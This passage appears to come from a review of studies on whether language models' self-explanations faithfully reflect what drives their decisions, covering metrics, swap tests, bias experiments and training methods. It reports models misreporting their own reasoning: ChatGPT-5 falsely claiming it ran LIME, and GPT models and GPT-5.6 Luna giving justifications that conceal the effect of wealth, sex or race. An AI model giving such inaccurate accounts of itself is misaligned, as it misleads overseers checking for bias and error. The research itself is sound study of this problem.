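These results make a very large effect of the role unlikely, but the intervals are about 7 points wide. The professional and specialist prompts differ by 3.6 points. If the two samples were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points, so the true difference could still be 8 points, nearly as large as the 10-point range among the 14 higher-scoring models.

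The check used only one model, so it also can't show whether rewording the request would change how models rank. It didn't test larger changes to the request either, because every version asked for a detailed assessment, a list of the most important factors and a level of confidence.

In a separate comparison of Qwen 3 models, observers saw the model's full reasoning trace instead of its explanation. NSG was consistently lower with the traces. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. The relevant factors may be harder to find in the traces, or asking directly for an explanation may prompt the model to name them.

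### The ceiling set by inconsistent answers

No observer can predict every answer if the model answers the same question differently from one run to the next. To find the highest possible score, the researchers ran Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B repeatedly, identified each model's most common answer to every question, and calculated the score of an observer that always predicts that answer. The result was 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma.

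Qwen scored 35.6% and Gemma 34.9%, so inconsistency explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. Although their scores are similar, Qwen achieves 46% of its possible gain and Gemma 38%.

In a faithful explanation, a model might admit that its choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked its answer "arbitrarily" in a dilemma where five people would die either way. NSG can't show whether this was true, because the researchers collected only one answer to each question.

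Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, account for inconsistency in a model's responses by sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as changing the model's behaviour only if it moves the rate of that behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Most of their prompts come from real conversations, so their method also works beyond yes-or-no questions. They gave observers three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved on predictions made from the conversation alone.

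### How the observer and the second question change the gain

Weaker observers gain more from explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Some of this gain comes from wrongly predicting a change less often. When the explained model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen 3 32B made this error 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Almost any text that supports the original answer, faithful or not, might have this effect.

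The observers mostly agreed on the ranking of the 18 models, with a coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. But the ranking can change with the information observers start from. Another analysis of the Qwen 3 models measured starting accuracy using observers who hadn't seen the original question or answer. Qwen 3 0.6B then had the largest gain in its family instead of the smallest, because it gave almost the same answer to everything and observers could learn a lot from even one answer. Scores also depend on the choice of pairs. Qwen 3 32B's score fell as the two profiles in a pair became less similar.

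Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of writing the second question. They tested explanations of the answers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B gave on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the observer, GPT-4.1, by 23 points when the second question changed a word such as "all" to "some". The same reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point when the second question added background facts, because the observer was already right 82% of the time without it.

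Much of the observers' improvement came from guessing more often. Observers could decline to predict, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. On one set of questions, GPT-4's reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as an observer from 48% to 81%. GPT-3.5 guessed on 91% of the questions, up from 57%, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%. On another set, explanations made its guesses slightly less accurate, but its overall accuracy still rose by more than 20 points.

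In the same study, 28 volunteers had to guess every time, and their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, so the explanations clearly persuaded them, but there is little evidence that the explanations helped them guess correctly.

An observer may also ignore a useful explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on samples chosen so that each classifier was right half the time. An observer that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Observers with no examples or explanations scored above 70% on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifiers' errors. Adding explanations,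 which came from separate methods and not from the classifiers, usually changed the scores little. Explanations helped most on a difficult emotion dataset, where the observers could rely less on their own judgement. A small gain on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

If any sensible explanation helped an observer as much as the model's own, NSG would reveal little about the model being explained. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer. The test includes at most three models per family and excludes observers related to the model that wrote the explanation.

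| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In all five model families, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers better than other models' explanations did. In one pair of employees from the staff turnover data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first, a new employee, would leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low salary and junior post, given her age and degree. The second employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet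 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' answers correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

The flip rates and inserted-word tests lacked this kind of cross-model control, which keeps the question and the original answer the same and changes only which model writes the explanation. If explanations helped only by sounding sensible or by supporting the original answer, another model's explanation should help just as much. The advantage is therefore evidence that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them.

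That information accounts for only a small part of the NSG score, since explanations from another model family produced 88% to 95% of the gain. The advantage of a model's own explanations also varies by task, from 4.6 points on breast cancer to 0.9 on Moral Machines.

The source of the advantage is also unclear. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to introspect, or may have learned facts about themselves in training. Access to a private reasoning trace can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce one and still have an advantage. The advantage may not require self-knowledge. A model that has learned to associate short tenure with leaving will tend to use that association in both its prediction and its explanation. The explanation would then help observers predict the model, even if the model had no access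 to how it reached its prediction.

### Reasoning, explanations after the answer and attributions

A second swap test gives weaker support. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Each model's own reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions the most, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points more than the next best model's reasoning. With 1,204 pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On a measure that gives partial credit, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen better than Qwen's own did. The study also didn't require the two models to have given the same original answer, which makes any advantage harder to interpret.

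The type of explanation mattered much more than who wrote it. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions. The attributions come from an outside algorithm that measures how parts of the passage affect the answer, so they are not self-explanations.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
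| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The explanation types rank in the same order for all three models. The ranking of prompts may depend on the task, however, since reasoning before the answer had no advantage over explaining afterwards on StrategyQA. There, reasoning first gave average gains of 30 points with the weaker observer and 15 with the stronger one, compared with 32 and 16 for explaining afterwards.

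Much of the difference may come from how the SQuAD test works. The prompt gives the observer both questions, the original answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation can therefore help by supplying facts from the passage, even if it reveals nothing about the model. A randomly chosen sentence improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points, more than the explanation Llama gave after answering. In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine opened, and the model's reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The observer correctly predicted that the model would treat the question as unanswerable, but it could have done so from that statement alone.

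## Tests that change the named factors in practical decisions

People who supervise a model at work often need a short list of what decided its answer, so that they know what to check. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested such lists on two tasks. Models chose a financial advisor for a client or rated the risk of a prompt, then ranked the three factors that had most influenced the decision. The researchers changed the factors one at a time and compared the effects with the ranking.

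The study covers eight configurations of five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Each task had 100 synthetic cases. In the advisor task, the model reads a client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and picks one of 13 advisors. In the risk task, it reads an ordinary request with three or four risky passages added, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get round a model's safety rules (a jailbreak), and scores the prompt's risk from 1 to 5. The models had to choose their three factors from a fixed list, which was the 18 fields in the advisor task and eight risk categories in the risk task.

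### Necessity and sufficiency scores

A factor is necessary if changing it would change the decision, and sufficient if keeping it alone would preserve the decision. For each factor $f$, Pawar and colleagues estimated both from three trials:

$$\text{PN}(f) = \frac{\text{trials in which changing } f \text{ changes the decision}}{\text{valid trials}}$$

$$\text{PS}(f) = \frac{\text{trials in which keeping only } f \text{ preserves the decision}}{\text{valid trials}}$$

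Suppose a model picks an advisor and names the client's age as the main reason. To measure necessity, the researchers move the age to the opposite end of the scale and leave the other 17 fields unchanged. If the model now picks someone else in two of three trials, the necessity score is 0.67. To measure sufficiency, they keep the age and replace the other 17 fields with "unknown". If the model picks the original advisor in one of three trials, the sufficiency score is 0.33. In the risk task, they delete either the passage being tested or all the other risky passages, and even a one-point change in the risk score counts.

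The two scores often rank the same three factors differently. Across the models, the correlation between the two rankings ranges from 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. Yet the prompt requires a single ranking based on both whether a different value would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it. In the advisor task, no single ranking could match both scores well.

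Necessity scores also include effects that have little to do with the named factor. In a side test with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced the top-ranked risky passage with one from a different category, and the risk score changed in 71% of trials. When they replaced it with one from the same category, the score still changed in 31%. A prompt that had contained a jailbreak attempt, for example, still contained one after this second kind of replacement, so those changes must have come from the wording of the passage or from random variation in the answers.

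### How well the rankings matched the measurements

Pawar and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each ranking with the measured scores. With three factors, the correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two adjacent factors are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives the average for each configuration.

| Configuration | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
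|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
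| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Every average is above zero, so the rankings contain some information. But in three of the four columns, the overall average is below the score for a ranking that is correct except for two neighbouring items swapped.

The configurations mostly keep their order on necessity from one task to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.71. On sufficiency, the rank correlation is exactly 0, so a configuration's rank in the advisor task doesn't help predict its rank in the risk task. GPT-5.4 at high effort, for example, falls from second in the advisor task to seventh in the risk task. With 100 cases, each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 0.15, so chance could account for many of these changes in rank.

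A ranking can also put three factors in the right order but leave out a stronger one. Pawar and colleagues checked whether any uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one. In the advisor task, this happened in 57.6% of responses when factors were scored on necessity and 58.1% when they were scored on sufficiency. In the risk task, the rates were 25.8% and 8.9%.

The risk task left much less room for omissions, so these rates don't show that its explanations were more faithful. A client profile has 15 uncited fields, but a risk prompt has at most one uncited passage if the model cites only passages that are present. If half the risk prompts had four passages, a model that picked three at random would omit a stronger one in at most 37.5% of prompts. A model that picked three of 18 fields at random would omit a stronger one almost every time. Compared with random picking, the 57.6%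 for advisors is a better result than the 25.8% for risk.

The advisor rates probably also overstate the problem. Each score comes from three trials, and the best of 15 such scores will often be high by luck. If 15 uncited fields each changed the decision a third of the time, and the trials were independent, at least one would score 0.67 or more in 99% of cases. The researchers turned off random sampling, which should make repeated trials more alike and reduce the effect of luck. The three cited fields still had a higher average necessity score (0.584) than the three highest-scoring uncited fields (0.561), which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

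In the risk task, the models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score. In the advisor task, by contrast, the fields that models cited most were also the most influential on average, with a correlation of 0.90 between citation frequency and necessity across the 18 fields. A model can therefore be roughly right about what matters for clients in general but still often be wrong about a particular client.

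### Choosing the right factors and ordering them

GPT-5.4 was better at choosing which factors to cite when its reasoning effort was higher. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited factors improved less consistently. In the advisor task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort. Reasoning may also have changed the decisions themselves. If reasoning makes the model rely more on the obvious fields, its list becomes more accurate even if the model is no better at identifying what influenced its decisions.

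Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 swap places in the advisor task, depending on whether one scores the choice of factors or their order:

| Advisor task | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a factor with higher necessity | 51% | 64% |
| Left out a factor with higher sufficiency | 52% | 76% |
| Order correlates with necessity | 0.181 | 0.571 |
| Order correlates with sufficiency | 0.169 | 0.273 |

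Opus more often included the strongest factors, and Sonnet was better at ordering the factors it named, but neither the necessity score nor the sufficiency score establishes both differences. On necessity, Sonnet's lead in ordering is well beyond chance, but Opus's 13-point lead in selection is just within the margin of error. On sufficiency, Opus's lead in selection is clear, but Sonnet's lead in ordering could be due to chance. In the risk task, Sonnet was also slightly ahead of Opus in ordering factors.

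### Why a repeatable explanation need not be faithful

Before the main test, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 formats for the request. The formats differed in the style of the list, the tone of the instruction and the layout of the reply, and some included a statement that the model's explanation would be evaluated. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words, and one gave it the fixed list.

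The researchers measured instability as the share of the three positions whose text changed when they asked the same question again. The fixed list cut instability from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk task, compared with an otherwise identical prompt that allowed free wording. Much of this drop occurs because the fixed list prevents the model from paraphrasing. With free wording, a model that writes "saving for retirement" one time and "retirement savings" the next counts as having changed its explanation.

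A lower instability means the model gives the same report more often, but the report can be wrong every time. If a model named financial goals, age and investible assets for every client, its instability would be 0, even for clients whose marital status had determined the decision. A fixed list of factors could also make reports less faithful, for example if models favour those near the top.

The researchers did not measure faithfulness under the 12 free-wording formats, so the study can't settle this. They wanted a fixed list because free wording is hard to match to input fields. They also tried four further prompts that changed how the model arrived at its ranking, for example by having it simulate changes to the input or criticise and revise a first draft. They checked the resulting rankings against necessity only. The effects varied by model and task, and none was consistently better.

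*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the repeatability and faithfulness of explanations can differ. Four small models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two options with four attributes each and named the most important attribute. In the drugs theme, for example, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each low, medium or high. The other themes were public policy and software.

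To find out what had actually driven the choices, the researchers fitted a regression to each model's answers on 400 other problems:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's lead over B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's weight, inferred from the model's choices. The driver of a choice is the attribute whose product $\beta_f d_f$ most favours the option that the regression predicts. On new problems, the regression predicted 80% of choices correctly, and the models named the driver 61% of the time.

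In a second method, a model got the same problem in a new session and rated from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was. Freedman and Toni tested both methods on 12 runs of each problem, three for each of four prompt versions.

| | Naming directly | Rating every attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree on the top attribute | 62% | 69% |
| The most common answer matches the driver | 57% | 56% |
| Two runs agree on the choice | 73% | 84% |
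| The most common choice matches the regression | 87% | 74% |

The ratings were more repeatable but did not identify the driver more often. For the choice, the more repeatable method agreed with the regression less often.

The regression only estimates what drives a model, so Freedman and Toni also tested it by removing attributes. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the estimated driver, removing the estimated driver changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. The explanations had often named an attribute that mattered, but less than another one did. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had similar estimated influence. The named attribute and the estimated driver differed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two were closest, and in 11% in the quarter where one was furthest ahead.

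In this study, the differences between models are largely consistent across themes. The table shows the share of attributes named by the models that matched what drove their decisions.

| Model | Drugs | Policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 72% | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 55% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano, reasoning | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 51% | 70% | 59% |
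| Qwen 3 14B, reasoning | 63% | 79% | 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 66% | 50% |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning | 42% | 46% | 43% |

Splitting these 24 scores in the same way as the flip rates of Llama and Qwen attributes 71% of the variation to the model and its reasoning setting, 23% to the theme and 7% to the interaction. Kishore's coefficient $G$ is about 0.87, so a model's score on one theme is a good guide to its scores on the others. We would expect this if a model were about equally faithful across tasks of the same kind, since the three themes share one structure and differ mainly in the names of the attributes. Some of the difference between models may come from how predictable their choices are. Ministral with reasoning had the lowest average over the three themes, and the regression also predicted its choices worst, at about 65%. When the regression fits a model badly, even a correct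 report will often fail to match the estimated driver.

### Record matching under three prompting strategies

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues varied the prompt more thoroughly in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026). They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, for example whether a "Nikon D850" in one shop is the same camera as a "Nikon D750" in another. On ten datasets, each model gave its answer, a score for the importance of every field or word, and a counterfactual, such as changing "D850" to "D750".

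The researchers used three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples that included explanations. Different strategies often led to different rankings of the fields for the same pair of records. The rank correlations between strategies were mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The rankings also depended on whether a model scored whole fields or single words. Averaging the word scores within each field often gave an order that had almost no correlation with the order from the field scores.

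The study measured faithfulness by removing a growing share of the features that a model had rated highest and tracking how well it still matched records. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of matching performance against the share removed. A lower score is better because it means that performance dropped more when those features were removed. For counterfactuals, the study measured validity, which is the same as the flip rate. The table compares the models' own explanations of whole fields with those from outside methods, which query the model on many edited records.

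| | Self-explanations | Outside methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Validity of counterfactuals | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The outside methods can test whether an edit works before they propose it, whereas a model has to get its counterfactual right the first time. The outside methods also need many more queries to the model.

The effect of the prompting strategy depended on the model. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples both significantly improved faithfulness and validity over the plain request when the explanations covered whole fields, but the differences largely disappeared for single words. For Claude, only two of 12 comparisons between strategies were significant. But these strategies differ much more than paraphrases do, and the worked examples gave the models explanations to imitate.

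Claude's explanations also changed considerably from one strategy to another while their faithfulness hardly changed, which shows that agreement between explanations is distinct from faithfulness. The best model depended on the type of explanation, as Madsen and colleagues also found. ChatGPT-5 gave the most faithful importance scores, and Claude's counterfactuals had the highest validity.

One weakness of the faithfulness score is that it tracks how accurately a model matches records, not whether the model changes its own answer. On one dataset of watches, Llama had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.59, compared with 0.96 for ChatGPT-5. A model that starts with lower accuracy tends to have a smaller area under its curve, which makes it look more faithful. Also, if a misleading word caused a wrong answer, removing the word may correct the answer, which raises accuracy and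 makes a good explanation look unfaithful. This could partly explain why Claude's faithfulness score was much better (by 0.47) for correct answers than for wrong ones under the plain request.

Teofili and colleagues also asked each model 20 times how it had produced its scores. Claude's replies consistently described a simple rule in which fields that differ between the records get positive scores, fields that match get negative scores, and the size of the score depends on how informative the field usually is. The replies compared this rule to LIME, the algorithm that fits a regression to many random deletions, but said that Claude had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5's replies usually claimed that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, although several said that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama's replies described different methods from one record to the next, including word similarity,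 word frequency and setting every score to zero.

None of the models had run an algorithm of this kind, so ChatGPT-5's description of its method was false, even though its importance scores were the most faithful of the three. A model can evidently identify the fields that matter without being able to report how it did so.

### Social-bias and medical questions

A model may have learned to leave some influences out of its explanations when it makes decisions about people, though there is no obvious reason for it to do so in record matching. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its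 explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. For each concept in a question, such as the applicants' ages, they had GPT-4o rewrite the question with that concept changed or removed. The causal effect (CE) of the concept is how far this shifts the distribution of the model's answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations for question $x$ is the correlation between the two over its concepts $C$:

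$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \operatorname{corr}_{C}\bigl(\text{CE}(x, C),\ \text{EE}(x, C)\bigr)$$

The tests used 30 social-bias questions and 30 medical questions, with 50 responses sampled for each version of a question. The social-bias questions come from BBQ, and most of them don't give enough information for a definite answer. The medical questions come from licensing exams.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
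|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Social bias, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Five social-bias questions with a clear answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Medical | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The 90% intervals are too wide to rank the models. On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5's interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 and GPT-4o's from 0.24 to 0.86. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on these questions, at 0.81, so the size trend in other tests doesn't appear here.

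All three models did very well on the five questions with a clear answer. One question describes a driver who gets out to argue while the other person stays in the driver's seat, and asks who stayed in the car. The answer depends on what the two people did, and the explanations cite those actions. A model's score on a topic therefore depends heavily on how many questions have one obvious deciding factor. This is consistent with Freedman and Toni's finding that mismatches were rarer when one attribute was far ahead of the others.

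Most of the difference between the GPT models' scores came from their decisions. In another question, a rich man checks an oven for a bake sale while a low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. Both models' explanations nearly always cited the men's tasks and almost never their wealth. The tasks did affect GPT-3.5's answers more than wealth did, so it scored 0.72. GPT-4o scored −0.34 because wealth had a large effect on its answers and the tasks had almost none.

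Mentioning the men's wealth made both GPT models more cautious. They almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. Without that information, they often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models not to judge people when a social group is mentioned. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed this caution, while GPT-3.5's more often concealed bias, so GPT-3.5 may be the more harmful of the two despite its higher score.

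The instruction to avoid stereotypes also changed the decisions more than the explanations. GPT-3.5 answered "undetermined" more often, so changing what people did had less effect on its answers, but its explanations cited people's actions as before. A prompt can therefore lower a faithfulness score by changing only the model's decisions. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61, though the intervals are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance.

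A correlation within one question also doesn't reflect how large the effects are. An example is a question about whether a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook is productive. Changing any concept in it had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-4o and Claude, with causal effects of 0.02 or 0.03. Their explanations always cited what the two people were doing, yet still scored 0.80 and 0.82 for faithfulness.

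On the medical questions, the omissions are harder to attribute to safety training. In one question, the model must choose a long-term treatment for a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The medical scores are not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers only removed medical details and did not replace them.

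### Small influences and newer models

Omitting a factor from an explanation is less serious if the factor had little effect on the decision. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) measured such effects by having GPT-4o mini and six small open models choose among five fictional doctors whose ratings, fees, names and other details varied at random. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of selection by 31.4 percentage points, and the models mentioned ratings in 57% to 91% of their reasons. A female name increased the chance by 2.5 points, but at most 0.03% of reasons mentioned gender. Being last on the list lowered the chance by 6.2 points, and at most 4% of reasons mentioned position.

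The models gave only one or two sentences of reasons, and a summary that short could leave out gender and still fairly describe what mattered most. But someone checking for discrimination would care about an influence of 2.5 points, and would not find it by reading the reasons. Gillani and Baig also tried newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 50 sets of doctors each, but reported only the models' choices.

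Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, compared choices with written justifications in models as recent as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, without asking for a ranking of factors. In their game, another participant reports the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, and the model states how reliable the report is. A value of 0.5 means the model ignores the report. The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

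GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, ignored 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% of those from participants described as white. In one justification, it wrote that it did not adjust reliability for the participant's race, gender or profession, and then ignored a Black professor's report. That statement may have been true of this session, since Luna sometimes ignored white participants too, but it was false as a general account of the model's behaviour. The wording of a justification was also a poor guide to the decision. Luna wrote that it ignored the professor because it had no independent information about his honesty. Opus 5 likewise wrote that it had no track record for a white participant, but gave that participant's report a reliability of 0.9.

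The pattern differed even between models from one developer. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Terra ignored 35% of reports from Black participants and 47% from white ones. Opus 5 never ignored a report in 1,320 sessions. The pattern also changed with the prompt. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, the share it ignored rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. The warning widened the gap from 21 to 35 percentage points, so a justification that omitted race would have hidden a larger influence than before.

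## Whether training for faithful explanations carries over to other tasks and explanation types

Comparing two models can't easily show whether faithfulness is a single ability, because the models differ in many ways at once. Training studies instead change one model and then test it under other conditions. If faithfulness is a single ability, a model that learns to name the words that determined its labels for tweets should also explain its labels for news headlines better and write better counterfactuals. If each score reflects a separate habit, the model should improve only on the task and type of explanation it was trained on.

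This inference can be wrong whether or not the training carries over. A general ability might exist even if training on one narrow format doesn't improve it. Scores can also rise together for reasons unrelated to explanation. For example, if training makes a model's answers easier to flip, the model will pass more self-consistency checks on every task.

### Building explanations that are likely to pass

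Doi and colleagues trained two sizes of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The models did three tasks: judging whether a tweet is positive or negative (Sentiment140), whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and which of four topics a news headline belongs to (AGNews).

With no truly faithful explanations to train on, the researchers built substitutes from each model's behaviour. In each text $x$, they blanked out every word $w$ in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's label $\hat{y}$ fell:

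$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The word with the largest drop became the attribution, and the text without that word became the redaction. For the counterfactual, a Tulu 2 model filled the blank with a word that suited the second most likely label. The researchers then trained a separate model for each task and explanation type on 50,000 of these one-word explanations. They mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu 2's original instruction tuning so that the models wouldn't lose other skills.

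Most of these substitutes still fail the check. On 1,000 tweets, removing the chosen word changed the 7B model's verdict 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model itself named. With only two labels, if removing any single word flips the verdict, removing the word with the largest drop will too, so 34% is roughly the highest attribution score the untrained 7B model could get on tweets. The equivalent for the 13B model is 30%.

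The table gives pass rates before and after training on the same task and explanation type.

| Model and task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 12.0% → 30.0% | 10.2% → 27.1% | 17.3% → 24.1% |
| 7B, SNLI | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 7.6% → 17.0% |
| 7B, headlines | 24.8% → 19.9% | 23.7% → 32.3% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
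| 13B, SNLI | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| 13B, headlines | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 cells. On tweets, the trained models' attributions came close to the limits for the untrained models, though training may have changed those limits.

The attribution results are the easiest to trust, because the models nearly always followed the required format both before and after training. For redactions and counterfactuals, the untrained 13B model followed the format on only 536 to 2,743 of about 5,000 texts, while the trained versions did so on more than 4,500. Replies that break the format don't count toward the scores, so the 13B scores before and after training on these two explanation types come from largely different sets of texts.

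### New tasks, new explanation types and longer lists

Attribution training carried over to new tasks. After training on tweets, the 13B model's attributions improved by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on headlines. Training directly on those tasks gave gains of 12.2 and 9.6 points, so about half the benefit transferred. Training on redactions or counterfactuals didn't reliably help on tasks the model hadn't trained on.

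Doi and colleagues report that, within a single task, training on one type of explanation consistently improved other types. For example, a model trained to name the decisive word in a tweet also got better at blanking it out or replacing it. But some of these results are based on very few explanations. After attribution training, the 13B model produced only 175 usable redactions of tweets and one usable redaction of a headline. Four of the 18 combinations have fewer than 50 usable explanations. The combinations with the most data, at least 3,293 explanations each, are those in which a model was trained on redactions or counterfactuals and then had to list words.

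Transfer between explanation types is also less surprising because the researchers built all three types from the same word. A model that has learned which words usually decide the sentiment of a tweet can use that knowledge in any format. This would explain why redaction and counterfactual training helped with other formats but not with other tasks.

Doi and colleagues argue that the models learned more than a fixed strategy. After the 13B model was trained on tweets, its successful attributions often named words such as "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. The model had clearly adapted to the new task. But a person sorting headlines by topic would pick out the same words, so we can't tell from the lists whether the model was using self-knowledge or good judgement about headlines.

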